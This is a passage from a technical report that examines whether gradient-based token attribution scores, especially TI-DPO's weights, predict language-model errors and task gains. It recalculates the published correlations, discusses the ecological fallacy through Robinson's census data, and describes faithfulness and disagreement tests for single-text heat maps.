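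One pair of heat maps in the paper nevertheless fits the original idea well. When Falcon-40B wrongly named Robert the Bruce as the Scottish hero made guardian of Scotland in 1297 (it was William Wallace), the scores were spread over the whole question. When it correctly placed the resort town of Sliema on Malta, the scores were concentrated on "town" and "island". But a faithful map would need to highlight "Sliema", because that word identifies Malta, and replacing it with "Palma" should change the answer to Majorca.

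The low AUROC values are partly due to the choice of target. About 96% of the responses began with a line break, so most of the scores explained why the model started a new line rather than why it chose its answer. Snyder and colleagues also tried combining signals from all the generated tokens but saw no meaningful improvement. Values as low as 0.34 are odd, because a classifier that had learned nothing should score about 0.5. They suggest that the classifier was unreliable, so a better one might still find something useful in the scores.

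#### More recent methods

*DioR* (2025) reports clearer differences between right and wrong answers. Before the model starts writing, it uses the entropy of integrated gradients over the question to judge whether the model can answer, and looks up documents if it can't. *TPA* (2025) divides the probability of each generated token among seven sources, including the question, the retrieved documents and the model's feed-forward layers. It then groups the results by part of speech to flag, for example, nouns that depend unusually heavily on a normalisation step inside the model.

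Summarising many scores in one number is a problem for these methods as well as for TI-DPO. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) finds that taking the maximum over all the tokens of a response produces a noisy picture, while taking the average lets linking words such as "the" dilute the content words. It also finds that the scores for invented content words fall mostly on nearby words in the same sentence, as they usually do for linking words, and less on the source document. Shuffling the scores would remove this pattern, which depends on where they fall, but would not change TI-DPO's top-five mean.

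Gradients can also predict errors without scoring any tokens. In *Grad Detect*, Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026) follow each question with a fixed reply, such as "Sure", and compute the gradient of that reply's loss with respect to the model's parameters. Because the reply is fixed, the reference answer can't leak into the target. They average these gradients separately over questions the model is known to get right and questions it gets wrong, then measure how similar in direction a new question's gradient is to each average. A small classifier uses the similarities from all the layers to predict whether the model will get the new question right.

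On trivia questions, this method had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86 across 11 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, compared with 0.73 to 0.79 for the model's highest output probability and 0.74 to 0.81 for semantic entropy, which samples ten answers and measures how much their meanings vary. These results show that gradients contain information about correctness beyond the model's confidence. But the method doesn't score individual tokens, so these results don't show which words in the question mattered.

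The length of the gradient was much less useful in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026). They took the gradient of the average probability of the answer's tokens with respect to the parameters and used its squared length to predict whether the answer was correct. Averaged over four models, the AUROC was 0.52 on trivia questions and 0.55 on TruthfulQA. Asking the model whether its own answer was true achieved 0.69 and 0.55. The average of $p(1-p)$ over the answer's tokens, a simple measure of uncertainty that needs no gradient, achieved 0.60 on both. Combining it with the gradient length raised the TruthfulQA result to 0.63, the best of any method on that dataset.

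#### Simple baselines

A method that predicts errors has to improve on the probabilities a model already produces. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) lists several measures based on them. Sequence probability uses the log-probability of the whole answer, perplexity averages it over the tokens, and mean token entropy averages how evenly the model spreads probability over the vocabulary at each step. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) improves on mean token entropy by combining it with the highest entropy of any token in the answer. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, the combined score did best among methods that need only one run and the output probabilities.

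Internal signals sometimes have only a small advantage over such baselines. More and Pawar (2026), in *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, predicted wrong answers to maths problems from how widely a model spreads its attention. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.70 on GSM8K, compared with 0.69 for output probabilities and entropies. On harder problems, it was 0.67 compared with 0.63. The gain was larger with a 3-billion-parameter model, from 0.58 to 0.66, but this was measured on only 254 problems.

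TI-DPO's correlations of 0.18 to 0.35 correspond to an AUROC of about 0.60 to 0.70 when half the answers are right. Snyder and colleagues got a similar range, 0.59 to 0.72, from output probabilities, although they used different models and questions. TI-DPO's weights may therefore predict correctness no better than output probabilities, which don't require a backward pass.

### What the prediction is good for

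Predicting errors can be useful even if the scores misrepresent what the model relied on. A developer could have a system withhold answers that are likely to be wrong, send them to a person, or search for documents before answering, as in *DioR*. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the scores are normally distributed among both the right and the wrong answers. Keeping only the higher-scoring half of the answers would raise accuracy from 50% to about 57% if the correlation between score and correctness were 0.18, and to about 65% if it were 0.35.

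For these uses, the signal can come from difficulty, length or confidence, as long as it also works on new questions. Its source matters when someone wants to correct the cause of an error. A low score might correctly indicate that the answer about Mia is unreliable, but a developer who then rewrote the highlighted words could be changing words that had no effect on that answer.

The prediction also needs testing on the model it will be used on. Grünefeld and colleagues trained a classifier on the uncertainty estimates of three models and tested it on a fourth. The classifier did no better than guessing, and in some cases the relationship between gradient length and correctness was reversed.

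## Comparing scores with gains across tasks

Yang and colleagues also compared TI-DPO's median token weight on each of the six tasks with its gain, the number of percentage points by which its accuracy exceeded DPO's. Across the six tasks, the Pearson correlation was about 0.65, which they call moderately strong. This task-level correlation is almost twice as high as the strongest correlation they found within any one task.

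### The calculation

| Task | Median weight | Gain over DPO | Weight minus mean | Gain minus mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.33 | 4.7 | −0.205 | −0.533 | 0.109 |
| GPQA | 0.28 | 5.0 | −0.255 | −0.233 | 0.060 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.75 | 5.3 | 0.215 | 0.067 | 0.014 |
| IFEval | 0.75 | 5.7 | 0.215 | 0.467 | 0.100 |
| MMLU | 0.50 | 4.7 | −0.035 | −0.533 | 0.019 |
| HumanEval | 0.60 | 6.0 | 0.065 | 0.767 | 0.050 |

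The products add up to 0.352. The squared differences add up to 0.205 for the weights and 1.433 for the gains, so

$$r=\frac{0.352}{\sqrt{0.205\times 1.433}}=\frac{0.352}{0.542}=0.65$$

The paper gives the medians, the gains, their means and the final 0.65, but not the rest of the arithmetic. The working above and all the other task-level correlations, intervals and p-values below were recalculated for this report from the paper's published tables.

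Yang and colleagues give the mean gain as about 5.4, but the six gains average 5.23. The error doesn't affect their reported result of 0.65, which fits the correct mean. Using 5.4 in the formula would give 0.61.

### How little six tasks establish

Fisher's transformation gives a 95% interval of about −0.34 to 0.96 for the correlation, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate negative correlation to a nearly perfect positive one. If the two quantities were unrelated, six tasks would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 16% of the time (p ≈ 0.16). With six tasks, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to pass the usual 5% threshold. If the true correlation were 0.65, a study would need about 17 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting it.

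Leaving out one task at a time gives correlations from 0.54 (without GSM8K) to 0.77 (without HumanEval). So no single task is responsible for the positive result, but this is weak evidence about whether other tasks would follow the same pattern.

The gains are also close together, ranging from 4.7 to 6.0 points. On HumanEval, that 1.3-point difference is about two of the 164 problems. Each gain is an average over three models, and the gains for individual models can differ by much more. On IFEval, TI-DPO beat DPO by 4.0 points with the smaller Llama model and by 9.0 with Mistral.

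### Conflicting gains

Two of the six gains differ between the paper's tables. The calculation uses 4.7 for GSM8K and 5.0 for GPQA, but the scores in the main results table give 3.7 (73.0 minus 69.3) and 2.0 (26.0 minus 24.0). The larger figures aren't relative improvements either, which would be 5.3% on GSM8K and 8.3% on GPQA.

The correlation rises to 0.87 with the gains from the main table, with an interval of 0.20 to 0.99 and a p-value of about 0.02. Averaging the paper's three per-model tables gives 0.91. These figures strengthen Yang and colleagues' case, and their calculation may have understated the correlation. But changing just two of the twelve numbers made the result statistically significant, so its reliability depends on those two entries.

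The GPQA entry is especially hard to interpret because both methods score near chance. Each question has four answer choices, so guessing would score about 25%, and DPO and TI-DPO average 24.0 and 26.0. If 2.0 is the right gain, it may be small because the questions are too hard for these models, regardless of the token weights.

#### Gains in other experiments

Other researchers who trained models with TI-DPO did not find similar gains. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) compared TI-DPO with DPO on Olmo 3 7B, an open model, and averaged each result over three runs with different random seeds. The table shows the results for the three benchmarks also in Yang and colleagues' list, although HumanEval+ is a stricter version of HumanEval.

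| Task | Gain in the TI-DPO paper | Gain on Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval / HumanEval+ | 6.0 | −0.04 |
| GPQA | 5.0 or 2.0 | −1.71 |
| MMLU | 4.7 | 0.72 |

Across their 11 benchmarks, TI-DPO averaged 0.11 points below DPO. Its GPQA score had a standard deviation of 2.41 points across the three runs, almost twice the 1.3-point range that the original correlation depends on.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, tested DPO and TI-DPO on two Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters. One benchmark, AlpacaEval, measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answers to those of an older GPT-4. With a correction for answer length, the two models initially scored 9.2% and 33.6%. DPO raised these scores to 22.9% and 49.0%, but TI-DPO raised them to only 9.9% and 35.4%.

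Poor settings may explain this. Huang and colleagues took the settings for most methods, but not TI-DPO, from an earlier search for the best values. Weights that add up to 1 also require a much larger $\beta$, and when they tried such weights in their own method, they raised $\beta$ from 0.005 to 2.0.

Both experiments show that the gain on a task depends heavily on the model and the training settings, so a correlation based on one set of training runs could look quite different in another. Neither experiment repeats the original one exactly, so they don't show that the published gains are wrong.

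### High weights and concentrated weights

Yang and colleagues conclude that TI-DPO helps more on tasks with concentrated weight distributions. But the median measures how high the weights are, not how concentrated they are. For example, the weights 0.74, 0.75 and 0.76 have the same median as 0.10, 0.75 and 1.00.

The interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the weights, is a better measure of concentration. The paper reports the quartiles needed to calculate it.

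| Task | Lower quartile | Upper quartile | Interquartile range | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 5.3 |
| IFEval | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 5.7 |
| HumanEval | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 6.0 |
| GSM8K | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 4.7 |
| GPQA | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 5.0 |
| MMLU | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 4.7 |

The correlation between this range and the gain is about −0.57. Its direction supports the claim, because tasks with a narrower range tended to have larger gains. But the correlation shrinks to −0.34 without MMLU. If the gains are taken from the main table instead, it is −0.22 over all six tasks.

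"Concentrated" could also mean that a few tokens have most of the weight, which would fit Yang and colleagues' description of the weights as a spotlight. In that case, a high median is evidence against concentration. On TruthfulQA, three-quarters of the tokens have weights of at least 0.70, so the weights barely separate important tokens from unimportant ones. But in the rejected response to the headache question, the median weight is 0.09 and three words stand out.

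It is also unclear why the weights on a benchmark's tokens should affect the gain on that benchmark, because during training TI-DPO weights the tokens of preference pairs, not those of GSM8K or TruthfulQA questions. A high median weight on TruthfulQA doesn't show how strongly the method weighted similar text in training.

### Different variables at the two levels

Yang and colleagues argue that the correlation is stronger across tasks than within them because large differences between tasks magnify it, while noise weakens it among questions from one task. This could explain the gap if both calculations used the same quantities, but they use different ones.

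| | Within a task | Across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Data point | One question | One benchmark |
| Weight | Mean of the five largest | Median |
| Outcome | Whether the answer is right | TI-DPO's accuracy minus DPO's |

The mean of the five largest weights can differ widely from the median of all the weights. In the rejected headache response, the top-five mean is just under two-thirds, while the median is 0.09. Lowering the weight of "painkillers" from 0.91 to 0.30 would reduce the top-five mean by 0.12 and leave the median unchanged.

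The outcomes differ even more, because correctness describes one model's answer while a gain compares two models. If DPO and TI-DPO both answered the same 90 of 100 questions correctly, the gain would be zero, but the weights could still separate the 90 right answers from the 10 wrong ones. TI-DPO could also greatly improve performance on a task even if its weights were unrelated to which answers were right.

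The published tables allow a partial check. Replacing the gain with TI-DPO's accuracy on each task gives a correlation of 0.53 with the median weight. This depends entirely on GPQA, where both numbers are low, and without that task the correlation is −0.31. A full match would also need the average top-five mean for each task, which Yang and colleagues don't report. The 0.65 therefore describes a relationship between different quantities from those in the result for individual questions, so it isn't a task-level version of that result.

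### Other explanations for the pattern

The six tasks fall into two groups. GSM8K, GPQA and MMLU, which mainly test reasoning and knowledge, have the three lowest medians and smallest gains. TruthfulQA, IFEval and HumanEval have the highest medians and largest gains. Any property that differs between the groups could produce a positive correlation between medians and gains.

With the gains that Yang and colleagues used, the overall positive correlation comes entirely from the difference between the two groups. Within each group, the correlation is negative, at −0.68 for the reasoning and knowledge tasks and −0.82 for the others. Three points per group are too few to establish a negative relationship, and the −0.68 becomes positive with the gains from the main table.

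The gains from other training methods provide a stronger test. The main results table also gives scores for TIS-DPO, which weights tokens without gradients, and for GRPO and TPO, which Yang and colleagues describe as optimising whole responses. The next table shows how each method's gain over DPO correlates with the same six TI-DPO medians.

| Method | Correlation with TI-DPO's median weights |
|---|---|
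| TIS-DPO | 0.91 |
| TI-DPO | 0.87 |
| GRPO | −0.59 |
| TPO | −0.95 |

TI-DPO's weights predict TIS-DPO's gains slightly better than TI-DPO's own, although they were not used to train TIS-DPO. The medians may therefore reflect a property of the tasks that makes some methods work better than others. They may, for example, identify tasks where any sensible token weighting helps, which would be fairly favourable to TI-DPO. Yang and colleagues similarly suggest that TI-DPO does less well on reasoning because those tasks depend on the logic of the whole response. Under either explanation, the correlation would reveal something about kinds of tasks but would not show that the gradient had found the right tokens.

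Answer length could also contribute. When a method divides scores by their sum, tokens in shorter answers get larger weights on average, so a benchmark with short answers could have a high median for that reason alone. If training on preference pairs also improved short answers more than long solutions, the medians would correlate with the gains because of length.

Format could have a similar effect. IFEval checks explicit instructions, such as a required number of words, and HumanEval runs the model's code. Training a model to follow a required format more reliably can quickly raise its scores on both benchmarks, even if its knowledge hasn't improved. Code and formatting instructions also contain unusual tokens, which may affect the gradient scores.

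Tasks also differ in how much room they leave for improvement. DPO gets 30% of IFEval wrong and 43% of TruthfulQA, so similar gains in percentage points remove 19% of the errors on IFEval but 12% on TruthfulQA. When every gain is measured as a share of DPO's errors, the correlation between gain and median weight falls from 0.65 to 0.58. Room for improvement therefore explains little of the pattern by itself, but it changes which tasks appear to benefit most.

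Yang and colleagues could test several of these explanations with MMLU, a benchmark they already use, whose 57 subjects all have the same multiple-choice format. Calculating a median weight and a gain for each subject would give 57 data points instead of six, with much smaller differences in answer length. They could then check whether the medians still predict the gains after accounting for DPO's accuracy in each subject, and whether the medians predict TI-DPO's gains any better than they predict TIS-DPO's.

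## When averages fail to describe single examples

TI-DPO's correlation is about 0.65 across six benchmarks but only 0.18 to 0.35 across individual questions. Group-level and individual-level correlations often differ and can even have opposite signs, so a statement that is true of groups may be false of the individuals in them.

### Illiteracy in the 1930 census

The classic example comes from Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), which used the 1930 US census. Among people aged ten and over, 9.9% of those born abroad were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of those born in the United States, so foreign birth and illiteracy were positively correlated. Robinson then treated each state as one data point and correlated the percentage of its people born abroad with the percentage who were illiterate. This correlation was negative, and it was more negative across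 the nine larger census divisions.

| | Individuals | 48 states | 9 divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign birth and illiteracy | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |
| Being Black and illiteracy | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |

Immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate, so the state figures alone could suggest that immigrants were more literate than other Americans. Grouping can exaggerate a relationship as well as reverse it. In the second row, the correlation for the divisions has the same sign as the one for individuals but is more than four times as large.

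Inferring something about individuals from a pattern across groups later became known as the ecological fallacy. In 2011, Manfred te Grotenhuis, Rob Eisinga and S. V. Subramanian found that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data. The correct correlation across states was −0.46 instead of −0.53, so the reversal still holds.

In *Revisiting Robinson* (2009), Subramanian, Jones and colleagues warned of the opposite mistake, the individualistic fallacy. They reanalysed the 1930 census with a model that included both people and states. The states' racial and immigrant make-up did not account for the large differences in illiteracy between them, and school segregation laws had strong effects, especially on Black residents. An analysis of individuals alone would miss such effects. Similarly, a benchmark's format can affect a model's accuracy on every question, even if it doesn't explain why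 some questions are harder than others.

### How the two levels combine

Suppose that question $j$ in task $g$ has an attribution summary $x_{gj}$, such as TI-DPO's mean of the five largest weights, and an outcome $y_{gj}$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each question's distance from the overall mean has two parts, the distance of its task's mean from the overall mean and its own distance from its task's mean:

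$$x_{gj}-\bar x=(\bar x_g-\bar x)+(x_{gj}-\bar x_g)$$

The covariance of $x$ and $y$ is the average product of their distances from the mean. Multiplying out the two parts for $x$ and $y$ gives four products. Two of them combine a task's distance with a question's distance, and they average to zero because distances from a task's own mean cancel within that task. This leaves

$$\text{cov}(x,y)=\text{cov}_{\text{between}}+\text{cov}_{\text{within}}$$

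Let $\eta_x^2$ be the share of the variance of $x$ that lies between tasks, and $s_x$ the standard deviation of $x$ over all questions. The task means then have a standard deviation of $\eta_x s_x$, and the distances within tasks have one of $\sqrt{1-\eta_x^2}\,s_x$. The same holds for $y$. A covariance equals a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, so dividing the whole equation by $s_x s_y$ gives

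$$r=\eta_x\,\eta_y\,r_{\text{between}}+\sqrt{1-\eta_x^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_y^2}\;r_{\text{within}}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation over all questions, $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation of the task means (weighted by the number of questions), and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation of the distances within tasks, pooled over all tasks. Robinson published the same equation, rearranged to give the group correlation.

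The equation contradicts one of Robinson's arguments. He held that a correlation is certainly no larger within fairly uniform groups than in the whole population, and concluded that group correlations are usually larger than individual ones. But in his data on foreign birth, the equation's term for the states is negative, so the correlation within states must be higher than the total correlation of 0.118.

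#### Three invented tasks

Suppose a model answers 50%, 60% and 70% of the questions correctly on three tasks of equal size, and the mean scores of the tasks are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Across tasks, the correlation between mean score and accuracy is 1. Within each task, the scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.08 and have no relation to which answers are right. About 80% of the variance in scores lies between tasks, so $\eta_x=0.89$.

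The outcomes are very different, because each is either 0 or 1. Their overall variance is $0.6\times0.4=0.24$, while the variance of the three accuracies is only $(0.1^2+0+0.1^2)/3=0.0067$. The share between tasks is therefore 2.8%, which makes $\eta_y=0.17$, and

$$r=0.89\times0.17\times1+0=0.15$$

The correlation is 1 across tasks but 0.15 across all questions. The 0.15 comes entirely from differences between tasks, so the scores do not help predict which of two questions from the same task was answered correctly.

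### When a group result carries over

A result about groups applies directly to decisions about groups. For example, a developer choosing between DPO and TI-DPO for a coding product could reasonably rely on a well-supported pattern across many kinds of tasks, but would need more than that pattern to draw a conclusion about a single question.

Lancaster University's *Methods for Spatially Aggregated Data* explains the condition with a model in which an outcome depends on an individual's own value and on the average value of the group. Applied to questions and tasks, the model is

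$$y_{gj}=\alpha+\beta x_{gj}+\gamma\bar x_g+\text{noise}$$

Averaging over the questions in a task gives

$$\bar y_g=\alpha+(\beta+\gamma)\,\bar x_g+\text{noise}$$

Comparing tasks therefore estimates $\beta+\gamma$, but the effect of a single question's score is $\beta$. The two are equal only if $\gamma$ is zero, which means that a task's mean score doesn't help predict accuracy once the scores of its questions are known. In the example, accuracy rises by 0.1 for every 0.2 rise in the mean score, so $\beta+\gamma=0.5$. The scores have no effect within tasks, so $\beta=0$ and $\gamma=0.5$.

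If $\beta$ were 0.5 and $\gamma$ were zero, the three task means would look exactly the same. The slope would then apply to single questions, but the correlation would fall to about 0.08 within tasks ($0.5\times0.08/0.48$), where the scores have a standard deviation of 0.08 and the outcomes one of about 0.48. A study would need about 1,100 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. The correlation within tasks can therefore be weak even when the slope across task means fully applies to single questions.

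*Bias magnification in ecologic studies* (Webster, 2007) examines three ways group data can mislead, all of which could affect a comparison of benchmarks. Groups may differ in another way that affects the outcome, as benchmarks do in format and answer length. The effect may vary between groups, for example if high scores go with right answers in code but with wrong ones in trivia. Individual values may also contain measurement errors, which can distort both individual and group results.

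### Noise that disappears in an average

A task-level correlation can also be higher because averaging removes noise. If a share $\eta^2$ of the variance lies between tasks, and each task mean comes from $n$ questions, the reliability of the means is

$$\frac{\eta^2}{\eta^2+(1-\eta^2)/n}$$

The reliability of the task means is the share of their variation that reflects real differences between tasks. The rest comes from which questions were sampled. With 5% of the variance between tasks and 100 questions in each, the reliability is $0.05/(0.05+0.0095)=0.84$. Task means can therefore be quite precise even when the task accounts for only 5% of the variation between questions.

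Suppose this is true of both the scores and the outcomes, and that their true task levels are perfectly correlated but the two are otherwise unrelated. The correlation would then be about 0.84 between task means and 0.05 over single questions.

There could be a real link for single questions despite the 0.05, depending on what makes up the other 95% of the variance. If it is measurement error, such as chance in which answer the model sampled, the link may apply to every question but be too noisy to see. But if it is lasting differences between questions, the scores are a poor guide to single questions, and averaging over questions hides this.

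Repeated measurements can separate the two possibilities. When errors in the two quantities are unrelated, the expected correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

where $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of a single question's score and outcome. If the true correlation is 0.60 and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, the observed correlation is 0.27, which happens to match TI-DPO's average within tasks. A researcher could have the model answer each question ten times, and average the scores and the outcomes for that question. The reliabilities would rise to 0.91 and 0.87, and the correlation to about 0.53. If it stayed at 0.27 instead, measurement noise could not be the reason it was low.

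### TI-DPO's explanation

Yang and colleagues attribute the gap between their two results to large differences between tasks and noise within them, a combination of the two causes above. Neither cause can connect the two figures exactly, because TI-DPO's task-level and sample-level calculations use different quantities, but both allow a rough check.

The task-level correlation is positive only because tasks with high weights also tended to have large gains. This can happen even when the scores have no relation to the outcomes within any task, as in the three invented tasks. Large differences between tasks do not by themselves raise the correlation. If every task's median weight were twice as far from the overall mean, the correlation with the gains would still be 0.65. Larger differences do make the task means more reliable and give the tasks more influence on a correlation over all questions.

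Noise could in principle explain the weak correlation. To reduce a true correlation of 0.65 to 0.27, the reliabilities of the two measures would have to multiply to about 0.17, for example if both were 0.42. But two of the three sources of noise that Yang and colleagues name, varied prompts and uneven difficulty, are real differences between questions, so answering the same question again would not remove them. The third, randomness in the gradients, can arise only if the text changes between runs, because a fixed model and a fixed text always give the same gradient, apart from rounding. Yang and colleagues report no repeated measurements, so nobody can tell how much measurement error weakens the correlation.

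The gains also still seem very noisy after averaging. The standard deviation of the six gains is only 0.5 points. Suppose that, on 10% of HumanEval's 164 problems, one of DPO and TI-DPO succeeds and the other fails. The sampling error of the gain would then be about 2.4 points for one model, and 1.4 points for an average over three models if their errors were independent. Even the 1.4-point error is more than twice the standard deviation of the six gains. The error would be smaller on benchmarks with more questions, but precise measurement can hardly explain the size of a task-level correlation based on such gains.

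Yang and colleagues could settle this by recording each question's top-five mean and whether each method answered it correctly. The difference between the two methods' results would be 1, 0 or −1 for each question. Fitting Lancaster's model to these differences would give separate estimates of $\beta$, the part that applies to single questions, and $\gamma$, the part that applies to the task.

### Average faithfulness

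Tests of faithfulness usually report averages as well, so a method can pass a test even if its scores are wrong for the text that a reader has in front of them. Basu and Chakraborty developed ICE (Intervention-Consistent Explanation) to compare scores with chance, one text at a time. For each text, ICE keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, removes the rest, and measures how much of the original prediction survives:

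$$\text{NSR}=\frac{s(\text{kept tokens})-s(\text{empty text})}{s(\text{full text})-s(\text{empty text})}$$

NSR stands for normalised score retention, and $s$ is the model's confidence in its original prediction. In their illustration, a model is 78% confident that "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" is positive. It is 72% confident when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" are left, and 50% confident when the text is empty. The NSR is $(0.72-0.50)/(0.78-0.50)=0.79$.

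ICE then repeats the calculation with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of random sets that the high-scoring tokens beat, so 50% means they did about as well as a typical random set. In the illustration, they beat 46 of the 50, a win rate of 92%. Using sets of equal size avoids the bias that Huang and Chan found in tests where some methods keep more words than others.

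Basu and Chakraborty run the test in two ways, either deleting the unwanted tokens or replacing them with text from other examples, excluding words that would give away the correct label. They call the second method retrieval infill. With infill, the win rate in the illustration drops from 92% to 44%, because "gorgeous" and "seductive" no longer appear alone and other words can offset their effect.

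#### How often scores fail to beat chance

The study tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets of 500 examples each, scoring tokens by attention and by gradients. With deletion, the average win rate was below 50% in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method. Of those 18, 14 used gradients, which is half of the 28 gradient combinations.

Basu and Chakraborty overstate the case by calling all 18 results below 50% "anti-faithful". Most of these results show that the scores do no better than random sets of tokens, not that they reliably point to the wrong tokens. Only two are below 40%, and one is 49.6%, which is indistinguishable from chance.

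An average also hides how much the win rate varies between texts. Gradients had an average win rate of 46% for Llama 3.1 8B on short film reviews. The paper lists four of these reviews with a win rate of 0%, because the highest scores went to words such as "a" and "uses" instead of "gorgeous" or "funny". On its own, an average of 46% could mean that the scores were mediocre on every review, or excellent on nearly half and useless on the rest, so a reader can't use it to judge a single heat map.

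Only a very high average win rate rules out failures on many individual texts. If the average is $A$, the share of texts with a win rate of 50% or less is at most $2(1-A)$. The best gradient result was 97.2%, for Llama 3.1 on e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The scores therefore did no better than a typical random set on at most 5.6% of those texts. With an average of 70%, that could be true of up to 60% of the texts.

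#### Significance for single texts

ICE also calculates a p-value for each text. If $b$ of $M$ random sets do at least as well as the high-scoring tokens, then

$$p=\frac{1+b}{M+1}$$

With 50 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. Testing many texts produces some low p-values by chance, so Basu and Chakraborty correct for the number of tests.

One study tested four attribution methods on BERT across five datasets and reported the share of texts with a significant result. On long film reviews, the share was 57.4% with gradients and 33.2% with attention. On short reviews, it was 11.4% with LIME. In the other 17 combinations of method and dataset, no text had a significant result.

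Part of the reason is that short texts can rarely produce a significant result. In a five-word review, the top 20% is one word. About one in five random sets will consist of that same word, so the p-value can hardly fall below 0.2, even if the scores are perfectly faithful. A nonsignificant result for one short text is therefore weak evidence against its scores.

The result for a text can also depend on choices that have little to do with the scores. On e-SNLI, rewording the task in the prompt raised GPT-2's average win rate for gradients from 14.7% to 68.6%. On German reviews, GPT-2's win rate for gradients was 54.5% when the test kept 10% of the tokens and 42.0% when it kept half.

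#### Human rationales

Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether scores that match human judgement are more faithful. They used e-SNLI, in which people had marked the words that justify each answer. For each text, they divided the number of words chosen by both the method and the people by the number chosen by either. They correlated this overlap with the win rate on 351 to 493 texts for each of three models.

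| Model | Attention | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.016 | −0.018 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.033 | 0.019 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.016 | 0.012 |

With about 485 texts, the 95% interval for a correlation near zero extends about 0.09 on either side, so these results rule out anything more than a very weak relationship on this dataset. Each data point is one text, so this is direct evidence about single examples. If a heat map from one of these models highlights the words a person would have chosen, the reader learns almost nothing about whether the model relied on them.

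### Methods that disagree about the same text

Another way to check a single heat map is to compare it with one from a different method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most paid attention to the top five to ten features, so Krishna and colleagues measure agreement by the overlap between two top-$k$ lists:

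$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{\text{number of features in both top-}k\text{ lists}}{k}$$

Two lists of five tokens with three in common have an agreement of 0.6. This score should be compared with the agreement expected by chance, which is $k/n$ for two random lists of $k$ tokens from a text of $n$ tokens. For lists of five tokens from a ten-token sentence, chance agreement is 0.5.

Krishna and colleagues applied this and five other measures to six methods on four datasets, and found that the methods often disagreed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises their results as a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues also surveyed 24 data scientists, showing them pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how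 to resolve the conflict.

*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) reports similar problems in language models. It tests classifiers on artificial texts of only full stops and commas, where no token has any meaning. With ModernBERT, a recent version of BERT, plain gradients very often gave the highest score to the first token. This bias could help explain why gradients favoured the opening "a" in the film reviews that Basu and Chakraborty list. Two heat maps may also differ because their methods favour different positions, even if the model relied on the same words in both cases.

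The problem extends to explanations that models write themselves. *Entity resolution* is the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, such as one product in two catalogues. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compares the importance scores that models gave to parts of the records with the edits that the models said would change their decision. ChatGPT-5 and especially Llama 3.1 often proposed editing parts other than those they had scored highly. Claude 4.6 was more consistent.

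Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things, as gradient norms and integrated gradients do. Their agreement is also weak evidence if they share a flaw, such as a bias toward the first token. In either case, running the model on changed versions of the text shows better what it relied on.

### Checking one example

The following procedure combines the checks above for a single text. In an invented example, a company uses a language model to label customer messages as "urgent" or "routine". The model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.92 for the 12-word message "The kettle sparks when plugged in and the cord looks burnt today". The three words with the highest gradient scores are "sparks", "burnt" and "kettle".

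The counterfactual claim to test is that the label would change from "urgent" to "routine" if these three words were absent. The tester should choose the number of words and the outcome in advance, because choosing them afterwards makes it easy to find a result that looks good.

Removing the top words one at a time shows which ones matter on their own, and removing them together can reveal redundancy. The results below are invented.

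| Words deleted | Probability of "urgent" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.92 |
| "kettle" | 0.92 |
| "burnt" | 0.91 |
| "sparks" | 0.90 |
| "kettle" and "burnt" | 0.91 |
| "kettle" and "sparks" | 0.89 |
| "sparks" and "burnt" | 0.35 |
| All three | 0.34 |

No single deletion changes the label, but deleting both "sparks" and "burnt" does. Either word is enough to keep the label. Deleting "kettle" makes almost no difference in any combination, so its high score is misleading for this outcome.

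**Random sets of the same size provide a baseline.** A message of 12 words contains only 220 sets of three, so the company can test all of them instead of drawing a sample. If only the ten sets that contain both "sparks" and "burnt" change the label, a random set has a 4.5% chance of changing it. For longer texts with too many sets to test, reaching a p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 random sets, and 100 or more give a steadier result.

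The company repeats the test with a second kind of replacement, because deletion leaves "The when plugged in and the cord looks today", which no customer would write. It replaces the three high-scoring words with words of the same kind from routine messages, as in "The radio hums when plugged in and the cord looks short today". The result may depend on the substitutes, so the company tries 20 different sets. Each time, it also replaces three random words of the original message. The label changes in 17 of 20 runs for the high-scoring words and in 2 of 20 for the random ones.

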